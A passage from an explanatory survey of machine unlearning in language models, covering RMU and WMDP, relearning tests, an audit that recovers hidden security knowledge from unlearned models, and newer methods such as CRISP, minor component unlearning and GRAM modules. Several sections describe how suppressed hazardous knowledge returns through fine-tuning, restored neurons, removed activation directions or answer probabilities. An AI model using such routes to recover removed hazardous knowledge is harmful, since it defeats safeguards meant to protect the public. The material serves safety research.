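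The MMLU average covers 57 subjects and hides most of the unintended loss of knowledge. RMU preserved scores in college biology and college computer science, but those in virology and computer security dropped sharply, even though MMLU's questions on these subjects are only introductory. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the retain set, because Wikipedia articles on general subjects give RMU no information about which parts of virology to keep.

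Researchers still often compare unlearning methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports lower scores than RMU's on the hazardous questions and slightly higher scores on MMLU for both models tested.

### What a score near 25% can hide

Suppose a model contains the answer to every question in WMDP but has learned to reply "A" whenever a question is about malware. If the right answers are evenly divided among the four letters, it will score 25% on those questions without having lost any knowledge.

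A lack of biology knowledge would probably not by itself lower the biology score to 31%, as RMU did. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that knew no virology but could still read the options might well score above 31%. RMU therefore seems to have made Zephyr worse at reading the questions, whether or not it also removed the facts.

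Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's activations. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. But RMU scrambles activations, so a probe would find little even if the weights still held every fact. Li and colleagues themselves write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

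They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still wrote gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are a very small sample, but the result suggests that RMU is harder to get around with a clever prompt than an ordinary refusal.

### Training on some facts and asking about others

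As with the pruned models that regained their skills, researchers cannot tell from a relearning test whether a fact survived in the weights or came from the new text, unless they can compare the result with that of a model that never saw the material.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by choosing facts that a model cannot infer from one another. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their years, since knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of an unrelated one. They also removed overlapping questions from WMDP. They had each model unlearn all the facts in a dataset, then trained it on some of them and tested it only on the others. Since this training could not teach the held-out facts, any that the model recovered must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

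The tests covered several common methods, including gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. In every case, the model recovered at least 88% of its earlier accuracy on the held-out facts. This result applies to cases where the model had learned the facts in pretraining and was still good at other tasks after unlearning. The second condition matters because a method that wrecks the whole model may well destroy the unwanted facts too.

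The figure of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned. If a model got 60% of the questions right before unlearning, recovering 88% of that accuracy would bring it to 52.8%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still get 25% right by guessing, which is 42% of the original accuracy. Counting only accuracy above the guessing rate, about 79% of the knowledge came back in this example.

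*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay about the same experiments, concludes that current methods are much closer to refusal training than to removal. None of the methods came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. This makes sense if they suppress a whole subject in the same way, because training on any part of it then lifts the suppression from all of it.

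The essay considers real removal possible and suggests training models on documents full of false information about the subject. If the model cannot tell the false facts from the true ones, the true ones are of little use. The evidence so far is not encouraging, though better-made documents might still work. Training on incorrect facts was among the methods that failed Deeb and Roger's test, and when O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training of a filtered model, its score on the hazardous questions often went up.

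### Anthropic's audit of 23 unlearned models

Deeb and Roger inferred hidden knowledge from what models could do after more training. In November 2026, as part of their work on neurons for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden knowledge inside publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's computer security material.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the audit, which covered 23 models and 1,987 questions. In the usual test, where a model chooses A, B, C or D, some of the models scored close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A model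 that had lost the knowledge would rank it first on only about a quarter of them.

They found that unlearning had hidden the answers in two main ways. Both are side effects of training and don't involve a model deliberately pretending not to know.

In some models, text about computer security disrupts the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular kind of input sets off. The methods that look most successful on the letter test work this way. RMU's loss rewards very similar behavior, with scrambled activations on hazardous text and normal ones elsewhere.

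Training on documents and testing on questions probably encourages a model to recognize the hazardous subject and disrupt its own processing, rather than lose the knowledge. A method can lower the score on questions it has never seen only if its effect extends to the whole subject, and a model can learn this disruption much more easily than it can lose thousands of separate facts. The disruption would also affect harmless questions on the subject, which may be why RMU worsened performance in introductory virology and computer security.

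The best evidence for this mechanism comes from two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT (also the name of an early version of RMU). Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on security questions in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction from activations cannot add facts to a model, so the weights must have held the answers. These models started below 50%, so they were apparently among the nine in which the correct answer did not rank first on most questions. Passing that test therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

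In other models, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the model then suppresses it shortly before the output. Shone and Dunlap found this with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to withstand further training. The suppression comes from neurons that are active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times as strong, and up to several hundred times as strong with TAR. This is easy to explain for gradient ascent and NPO, because their losses depend only on the probability of the final answer, and changing the last stages of the computation is enough to lower that probability.

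In several of the unlearned models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. By comparison, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts in the first part of their work. If the unlearning methods had taken apart hundreds of facts, restoring a few dozen neurons should not have brought so many of them back. When Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model's preferred answer changed from García Márquez to Borges, whereas most of the 14 unlearned models' preferred answers had not changed.

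The audit covers only computer security, and picking the right answer out of four is easier than writing it unprompted. A model that can still pick most of the right answers may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the original. But the knowledge is evidently still in the model, which agrees with what Deeb and Roger found using a completely different method.

### Methods built to resist relearning

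Several groups have tried to make removal last. During training, TAR simulates attempts to restore the knowledge. This protects a model only against attempts that resemble the simulated ones. According to the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, resistance to one common kind of fine-tuning did not carry over to another. One commenter expects TAR could be adapted by adding the second kind to the simulation, but a developer cannot know in advance which kinds to include.

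#### CRISP

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) try to be more precise about what they suppress. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features, to look for features that are active on hazardous text and mostly inactive on harmless text from the same field. They first pick the features that occur more often in the hazardous text, then keep those that score above a threshold on nearly the same ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots use to select neurons for pruning. CRISP then fine-tunes the model so that the selected features become less active on hazardous text, without deleting anything. Two further loss terms keep activations close to the original on harmless text and on a few sentences that serve as examples of fluent writing about the subject.

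The table shows the results for biology in Llama-3.1-8B. ELM, another unlearning method, trains a model to treat the unwanted subject like a harmless one. Fluency, scored from 0 to 2, measures how well the model writes about biology.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
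| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP lowered the hazardous score the most and did the least damage, although the model's writing about biology still became clearly worse. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the model treated with RMU soon produced a string of unconnected words, while the CRISP model wrote about viral proteins. CRISP's lead was smaller in computer security. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, RMU lowered the hazardous biology score slightly further, to 27.8% compared with 29.7% for CRISP.

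Ashuach and colleagues call the result persistent because CRISP changes the weights. Many earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders only adjust activations while the model runs, and anyone who has the weights can skip that step. But changing the weights can also merely hide knowledge, as with RMU. The comparison uses multiple-choice accuracy and the quality of the model's writing, and neither measure involves further training. CRISP also suppresses features only in hazardous contexts, which sounds like the switch that Shone and Dunlap found. A test on independent facts, like Deeb and Roger's, would be more informative.

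#### Minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first asked why suppressed knowledge returns so quickly. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set and calculated their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning reversed those changes, often by more than 90%. The much smaller changes along the minor components survived relearning better.

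They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−a · σₖ² · T).

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and a is a constant. If a · T is 0.03, a component with a variance of 100 recovers by 95% and one with a variance of 1 recovers by 3%. Many texts on a subject share the dominant components, so training on some facts also moves the activations for all the other facts along those components. This would explain the results of Deeb and Roger.

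The formula also implies that the minor component in this example would recover by 95% after 100 times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, because different examples push the minor components in directions that cancel out. Their derivation treats the network as almost linear, so it is better as an explanation than as a guarantee.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the dominant components from each activation before calculating the loss, so training mostly makes changes along the components that relearning has trouble reversing. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers toward a right angle with their original values. They also combined MCU with an earlier technique from Sondej and Yang's *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)*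 (2025) that removes dominant components from the gradient.

They used a version of Deeb and Roger's test, with 80% of the facts for relearning and the other 20% for testing. The table gives the results for computer security.

| Method | MMLU | Hazardous questions after unlearning | The same after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
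| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU alone failed almost completely. Relearning brought the model back to within three points of its original score, although its 28.7% before relearning had suggested that the knowledge was gone. With all three techniques combined (last row), the score stayed near the guessing rate after relearning, and MMLU hardly changed. The combination did about as well on biology, with 26.4% after relearning, and on the years of historical events, with 30.9%. MCU also made relearning less effective in two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

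Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered the score after relearning by 18.6 points, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6. Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of this narrowing came from a higher score before relearning. Without MCU, that score was 20.2%, which is a little suspicious because it is below the guessing rate, and a model can reliably avoid right answers only if it still has some information about them.

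An experiment that removed the same number of other components provides better evidence for the theory. When Xiao and colleagues removed middle-ranking or random components, the score after relearning was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. The number removed also matters. On biology, removing two components gave a score of 36.7% after relearning, worse than leaving MCU out, while removing between 4 and 32 kept the score at or below 26.4%. A developer would have to run relearning tests to find a good number.

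Xiao and colleagues did not test whether special prompts could get the knowledge out, or whether it would return after quantization. Their main results also don't include a model trained without the hazardous text, so it is unclear whether such a model would score 31.6%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have passed a much longer relearning test. Guo, Wen and colleagues are pursuing another approach, which starts by locating the layers that hold most of the harmful knowledge.

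### Where suppression is enough

Li and colleagues respond to the relearning results by saying that RMU was never meant to survive fine-tuning. They intended it for a company that keeps its weights private and applies unlearning just before it offers the model to the public. Users can then send the model prompts but cannot restore its neurons or train it on hazardous papers. For these users, a model that breaks down whenever a hazardous subject comes up may be almost as unhelpful as one that never knew the subject. Suppression also lets the company keep the original model and give it to approved virologists and security researchers, if it can check who they are.

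This reply works for prompts, but many companies also let customers fine-tune their models. Li and colleagues say unlearning reduces the danger of harmful fine-tuning by customers because the knowledge is gone before they start, but Deeb and Roger's results contradict that. The company could apply unlearning again after each customer's fine-tuning, since RMU changes only three layers and needs little computation. It would then have to check every customer's model for damage, and customers in medicine or computer security would probably notice some.

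The company should also limit what users can see. An interface that returns only text is safer than one that also reports probabilities, because in 14 of the models in Anthropic's audit, the answer probabilities revealed more than the chosen letter did.

None of this helps once a developer has published the weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with relearning in open models, and they suggest it only as protection against people who use a downloaded model unmodified. Lasting protection requires a model that would have to learn the subject for the first time, as a model trained on filtered data would. Distillation after unlearning trains a new model on the outputs of the suppressed one to try to achieve this without filtering the original training data.

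## Why unlearning cannot always reach the retrained model

Better unlearning methods might do less damage and leave less knowledge behind, but some of them face a mathematical limit on how well they can work. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies local unlearning, meaning any method that uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term are both local.

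The difficulty comes from training in stages. A developer may train a model to follow instructions, then to recall some specialized facts, then to do mathematics, then to refuse certain requests. The order of these stages affects the final weights, but a local method has no information about it. Yu and colleagues call unlearning path-dependent because its result depends on this history.

### Training the two-weight model in stages

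The two-weight model from the opening section learned both examples together. Suppose the developer instead trains it on one example until the answer is right, and then on the other. Training on the retain input (1, 0) changes only w₁, while training on the forget input (1, 1) changes both weights by the same amount.

If the retain example comes first, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The model then outputs 1 for the forget input, but the training answer is 3, so both weights rise by 1, to (2, 1). If the forget example comes first, the weights go to (1.5, 1.5), and the retain example then lowers w₁ to 1, giving (1, 1.5).

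| Training | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Answer to retain input | Answer to forget input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain, then forget | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Forget, then retain | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Retain only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Retraining without the forget example gives the same model, (1, 0), for both orders. A local method can only raise or lower both weights by the same amount. Lowering them by 1 takes the retain-first model from (2, 1) to (1, 0), which matches the retrained model. The forget-first model can never match it, because its w₂ stays 0.5 higher than its w₁, while the retrained model's w₂ is 1 lower than its w₁.

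The closest unlearning can get to the retrained model is (0.25, 0.75). There, the unlearned model outputs 1 for the forget input, as the retrained model does, but 0.25 for the retain input. A developer who tested only the forget input would conclude that unlearning had worked perfectly.

### The theorem

Yu and colleagues prove a related result for linear models with more weights than training examples. The model learns two datasets, A and B, one after the other. In each stage, training minimizes

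‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where X holds the inputs, y the right answers and θ_prev the weights from before the stage. The positive number μ sets the penalty for moving away from those weights. The two possible orders give the weights θ_AB and θ_BA. Both models then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set.

The theorem assumes that the data come from continuous distributions and that no forget input is a combination of the others. It also assumes that the test inputs are varied enough to register any change along the forget inputs. After enough steps t, the average squared difference between the two models' answers to m test inputs is then at least

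C · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ,

where C and ρ are positive constants. The models therefore move apart exponentially. The proof has four steps:

1. The two orders give different weights with probability 1. They could agree only if the inputs in A were all at right angles to those in B, or if the answers happened to cancel exactly.
2. With probability 1, part of this difference lies along the forget inputs.
3. A step of gradient ascent adds (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the weights, where η is the learning rate and X_U and y_U are the k forget inputs and their answers. Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels y_U, which leaves Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U) Δₜ₋₁ for the difference Δ between their weights. Each step thus multiplies the part of Δ along the forget inputs by more than 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.
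4. The test inputs register the growing part, so the models' answers diverge too.

In the two-weight model, each step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies this part of the difference by 1.4. The two versions' outputs for the forget input start 0.5 apart and are about 14.5 apart after ten steps.

If two models are a distance d apart, at least one of them must be d/2 or more from the same retrained model. But the theorem is of little use for short runs, because its bound applies only after a certain number of steps, and long gradient ascent ruins any model. It also compares the models after equal numbers of steps, although a developer could stop at a different point for each. This second limitation does not affect the two-weight example, where no stopping point works for the forget-first model.

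In a master's thesis of the same title, Yu (2026) extends the theorem to some methods that add a retain term, and also proves that the divergence breaks the (ε, δ) guarantee used to define approximate unlearning.

### Language models trained in different orders

Yu and colleagues tested for path dependence in language models by fine-tuning five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion weights. The fine-tuning had four stages: following instructions, TOFU's fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The forget set was the 4,500 refusals. A developer would rarely want to remove refusals, but refusal training is a realistic example of a separate training stage.

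The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept the same order. Without the refusals, the four versions would be identical, so they share one retrained model. Applying gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO to each version gave 60 unlearned models.

The versions began to behave differently within a few steps of unlearning. In Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, the drop in accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark also varied by as much as 20% depending on when the model had learned the refusals. The versions may have started with different scores, so this figure does not show how far apart their final scores were.

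Chance explains some of the variation. Yu and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment with four random seeds, and the results for each order agreed closely during the first few steps but spread out later. Repeating the runs on the largest models, where the gaps were largest, would have been too expensive, so those gaps are the least certain. However, the divergence persisted when they changed the learning rate and its schedule.

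We cannot predict how a model will respond to unlearning by testing it beforehand. In Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, two versions that gave nearly the same probabilities to both the refusals and the retained answers still diverged during unlearning.

Unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last, in all but one combination of model and method. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect and suspect that the last stage fits its data especially well because the learning rate falls towards the end of training. The two-weight model behaves the same way. The retain-first version has just learned the forget example perfectly, so its gradient is zero and gradient ascent cannot start, whereas the forget-first version is already off by 0.5 and moves at once.

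Slower unlearning often did less harm to other abilities. At a high learning rate, however, the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned the refusals last was both the slowest to forget them and the most damaged.

The recency effect matters for TOFU because researchers teach the model about fictional authors and then immediately try to make it forget them. TOFU scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method removes something a model learned several stages earlier. On the paper's Princeton Language and Intelligence project page, Yu and colleagues argue that comparing unlearning methods without considering training order is unfair, because order affects each method differently.

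The order of training can also determine whether a model forgets an answer or only one wording of it. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B three replies to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded offers to help. They trained one model in each of the six possible orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the offers. In the two models that had learned the targeted wording first, the other offer also became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely, so unlearning left the other offer in place. The experiment used one small dataset and one base model, so this pattern may not be general.

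Other work has found that the order of examples matters both in fine-tuning before unlearning and in unlearning itself. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports that, for one pair of blocks of fine-tuning examples, reversing the order of the blocks changed a model's accuracy on a test by 9.55 percentage points. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* reports that, in image classifiers, changing only the order of examples within the forget set changed the balance between forgetting and retention.

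According to *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), the result of removing concepts from a language model one after another also depends on the order, especially if the concepts overlap. If two people ask for deletion, the developer may end up with a different model depending on whose request came first. Retraining without either person's data gives the same result in both cases.

### When the model and the forget set are not enough

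Methods that do more than follow gradients cannot always avoid these problems either, if they receive only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove this for any amount of computation in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*.

The two-weight model illustrates this. Training it on both examples together gives the weights (1, 2), and it still does if the retain example is changed to (0, 1) with the answer 2. But retraining without the forget example gives (1, 0) in the original case and (0, 2) in the new one. An unlearning method receives the same information in both cases, so it cannot return the right model in both. The best compromise, (0.5, 1), is about 1.1 away from each retrained model.

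The same thing happens with a median. The numbers −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and the numbers 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0. Deleting two zeros from each set changes the medians to −10 and 10. Radić and colleagues show that, for one standard linear classifier, deleting a single example can move the two retrained models arbitrarily far apart.

Adding randomness helps only to a limited extent. Suppose that 20 datasets lead to the same trained model but to 20 clearly different retrained models. The method's output has the same distribution in every case, so for at least one of the 20 retrained models, it lands nearby no more than 5% of the time. Retraining lands near that model almost every time. The method can therefore satisfy the definition of approximate unlearning with δ = 0 only if e^ε is at least about 20, which is a very weak guarantee. The proof also requires the method to leave a model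 almost unchanged when there is nothing to delete, since otherwise it could satisfy the definition by always returning the same useless model.

A model can avoid this problem by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much information this would take for a simple classifier that stores only its boundary, the lowest input labeled positive. With 1,000 examples spread over 1,024,000 possible positions, in an arrangement they construct for the proof, the boundary carries 10 bits of information about the dataset. To delete any set of up to 100 examples exactly, the model would have to carry at least 1,000 bits, because each deletion can expose a new boundary. This is a problem for privacy, since a model built to make deletion easy might have to memorize more of the data that people want deleted.

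It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Exact collisions, where different datasets give identical weights, seem unlikely in such large networks. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) described conditions under which two datasets can produce the same set of models, but *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites later work that found exact versions of this unrealistic with computer arithmetic. Radić and colleagues' theorem also covers nearly identical models, though its bound weakens as the models become easier to tell apart. Language models also memorize much of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this.

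### Using retained data or training history

Yu and colleagues describe an "impossibility triangle" for models trained in stages. An unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only forget-set gradients, it works without knowing the training history, and it matches the retrained model. Even two of these may not be achievable together. For example, knowing the order of training would not help a method match the retrained model if it can only move the forget-first model along (1, 1).

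A developer with access to the retain example can reach (1, 0) from either staged model by looking for the smallest weights that still give the correct answer for the retain input, which is the target Block and colleagues proposed. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) fine-tune on retained data while adding random noise, and prove guarantees for the result. Yu and colleagues object that methods that use retained data are hard to scale, because more varied training data usually requires a larger retain set.

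Unlearning can also fail when a method uses the retained data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In logistic regression, it found forget sets for which this combination moves the model away from the retrained model from the first step, so doing nothing would be better. This happens because the two sets are correlated, so a method cannot change the model's performance on one without affecting its performance on the other.

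When the forget set is chosen at random, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on any unseen data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the retrained model's accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen forget examples has at most a 1.3% chance of differing from its general accuracy by five percentage points or more. A method that pushes accuracy on these examples much lower than general accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. On image classifiers, some runs of the combined method improved the result without breaking the model, but removing 0.2% of the data this way took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

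Stored training history offers another way out. SISA uses it by going back to a checkpoint from before the deleted example. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use such a checkpoint without repeating the training that followed. They fine-tune the checkpoint on the forget set, record how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the final model. If they have retained data, they measure its effect on the checkpoint in the same way and add a multiple of it:

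θ_unlearned = θ_final − α · θ_forget + β · θ_retain.

In the forget-first version of the two-weight model, the only checkpoint from before the forget example is (0, 0). Training it on the forget example changes the weights by (1.5, 1.5), and training it on the retain example changes them by (1, 0). Subtracting the forget change from (1, 1.5) leaves (−0.5, 0), which gets the retain answer wrong. Adding 1.5 times the retain change gives (1, 0), which is the retrained model. The developer can find the multiplier of 1.5 by checking the retain answer, but there is no such simple test of whether α and β are right for a language model.

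Rezaei and colleagues report that their method often did better than existing ones on TOFU and two other benchmarks, and that it could work even with a checkpoint saved hundreds of billions of tokens before the forget data appeared in training. Its computation is proportional to the size of the forget set. But the developer must have kept a suitable checkpoint and know when the data first appeared in training, which is difficult to determine if copies of a document are spread throughout pretraining.

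### Looser standards and other goals

These results don't rule out an unlearned model being close enough to the retrained model for a particular purpose. If two unlearned models differ by four percentage points on a test, both could still be within two points of the retrained model, and a developer might accept that. The difficulty also depends on the data being deleted. Radić and colleagues cite work by Allouah and colleagues in which simple methods with guarantees deleted typical data well, while deleting unusual data could be harder than retraining.

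The theorems also don't apply to goals other than matching a retrained model, such as refusal, suppression and editing, which Yoon and colleagues treat as separate tasks. A company that wants its chatbot to stop giving out a phone number can test for that directly, whatever a retrained model would do. It still has to test different wordings on its own model, because the order of training can affect which wordings the method suppresses.

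## Removable modules and distillation

Pruning a skill out of a finished model harms other skills that use the same neurons. Developers can instead train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in reserved neurons, then delete those neurons. If they already have an ordinary model, they can apply unlearning to it and then train a new model to copy the result.

### Deciding which weights learn from which text

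In one version of the two-weight model, with the retain input (1, −1) and the forget input (1, 1), ordinary training gave the weights (2, 1), and deleting either weight made the retain answer wrong. Suppose the developer instead reserves w₂ for the forget example from the start. On the retain example w₂ is switched off, so training sets w₁ to 1. On the forget example both weights contribute to the answer but only w₂ may change, so it rises to 2. Deleting w₂ now leaves the retain answer correct, and w₁ has the value it would have had without the forget example.

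*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to neural networks. During training, the method multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, so the developer can choose which part of the network learns from each text. The whole network still helps to predict every word.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers and, on certain words in those stories, reduced how much the original neurons in the same layers learned. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

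Hiding some of the labels made training treat part of the forget set as ordinary stories, which imitates a filter that misses documents. Data filtering resisted relearning best when every label was present. When some were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at the retained stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once w₂ reaches 2 in the two-weight model, the model answers the forget input correctly, so an unlabeled copy of the forget example produces no error and w₁ stays at 1 even if it is free to change. If a filter missed the same copy, the model would learn it in full. Something similar seems to happen in language models. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal state, the words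 most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

The results were less clear in their largest test, which used a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so it broke the whole model. They repaired it with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and then trained it on two hazardous documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous papers, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The removal was therefore somewhat selective, but the loss on the hazardous papers had mostly recovered after only two hazardous documents.

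### Mislabeled text and leakage

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, work they did for Anthropic's fellows program. They reserve some neurons and attention heads for the forget set and sort the training text into three groups. Text labeled as forget data changes only the reserved weights. On text that is certainly harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights switched off so it learns to do without them. All other text trains the whole network as usual.

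To measure the effect of missed labels, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is about 0.7% of the unlabeled text. A data filter that missed the same text would have let a model train on all of it. This leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 64 million weights.

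A second experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels were realistically imperfect, because an article about medicine or chemistry may also contain biology. At equal performance on other subjects, the new method removed more knowledge of biology than either a filter that deleted only biology articles or a stricter one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

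Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on biology until it predicted the subject as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Filter for biology only | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Reserved weights, deleted after training | 350 |

The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5–6%, which may explain part of its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early so that both models were equally good at general knowledge. The two recovered the removed knowledge at about the same rate in the later stages.

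### How GRAM works

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the method to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. They add a small group of neurons, called a module, to every feed-forward layer for each subject they may want to remove. The output of a layer is

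h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large shared part of the layer and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and the shared part is always on. The label on the text determines what happens during training.

| Training text | What helps to predict it | What learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Shared weights, sometimes with one random module | Everything switched on |
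| Virology | Shared weights and the virology module | The module every time, the shared weights only some of the time |
| Unlabeled | Shared weights and all modules | Everything |

The random module in the first row trains the shared weights to work with or without modules. After training, the developer deletes the virology module from the copy that most users get and leaves it in the copy for an approved laboratory.

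In the main experiments, the shared weights also learned from 30% or 50% of the batches of virology text, although Anthropic's summary describes these weights as frozen during such training. Training the shared weights this way makes the module more useful when it is on, but what they learn about virology stays in the model after the module is deleted.

### Three experiments with GRAM

Roland and colleagues score their models with a compute ratio. They take an ordinary model trained on all the data, find the point in its training at which it predicted a kind of text as well as the model under test, and divide that point by the length of the full training run. A ratio of 1 means the model under test predicts that text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

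The first experiment used two million children's stories in 48 labeled topics. A model with 26 million weights had a module for each of four topics, including alien encounters. The table compares this model with separate models trained on filtered data, with LoRA adapters added to a model trained on filtered data, and with MaxEnt. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give every word equal probability on the text to be forgotten.

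| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes very close to filtering in every column. Relearning, however, undid almost all of MaxEnt's effect. Even filtering leaves a ratio of 0.78 on topics the model never saw, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing simple English. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside. The model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the aliens module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted.

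GRAM also worked with more topics. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of modules from 4 to 20, the ratio stayed around 0.88 for general stories, around 0.9 for retained topics, and between about 0.65 and 0.74 for forgotten topics.

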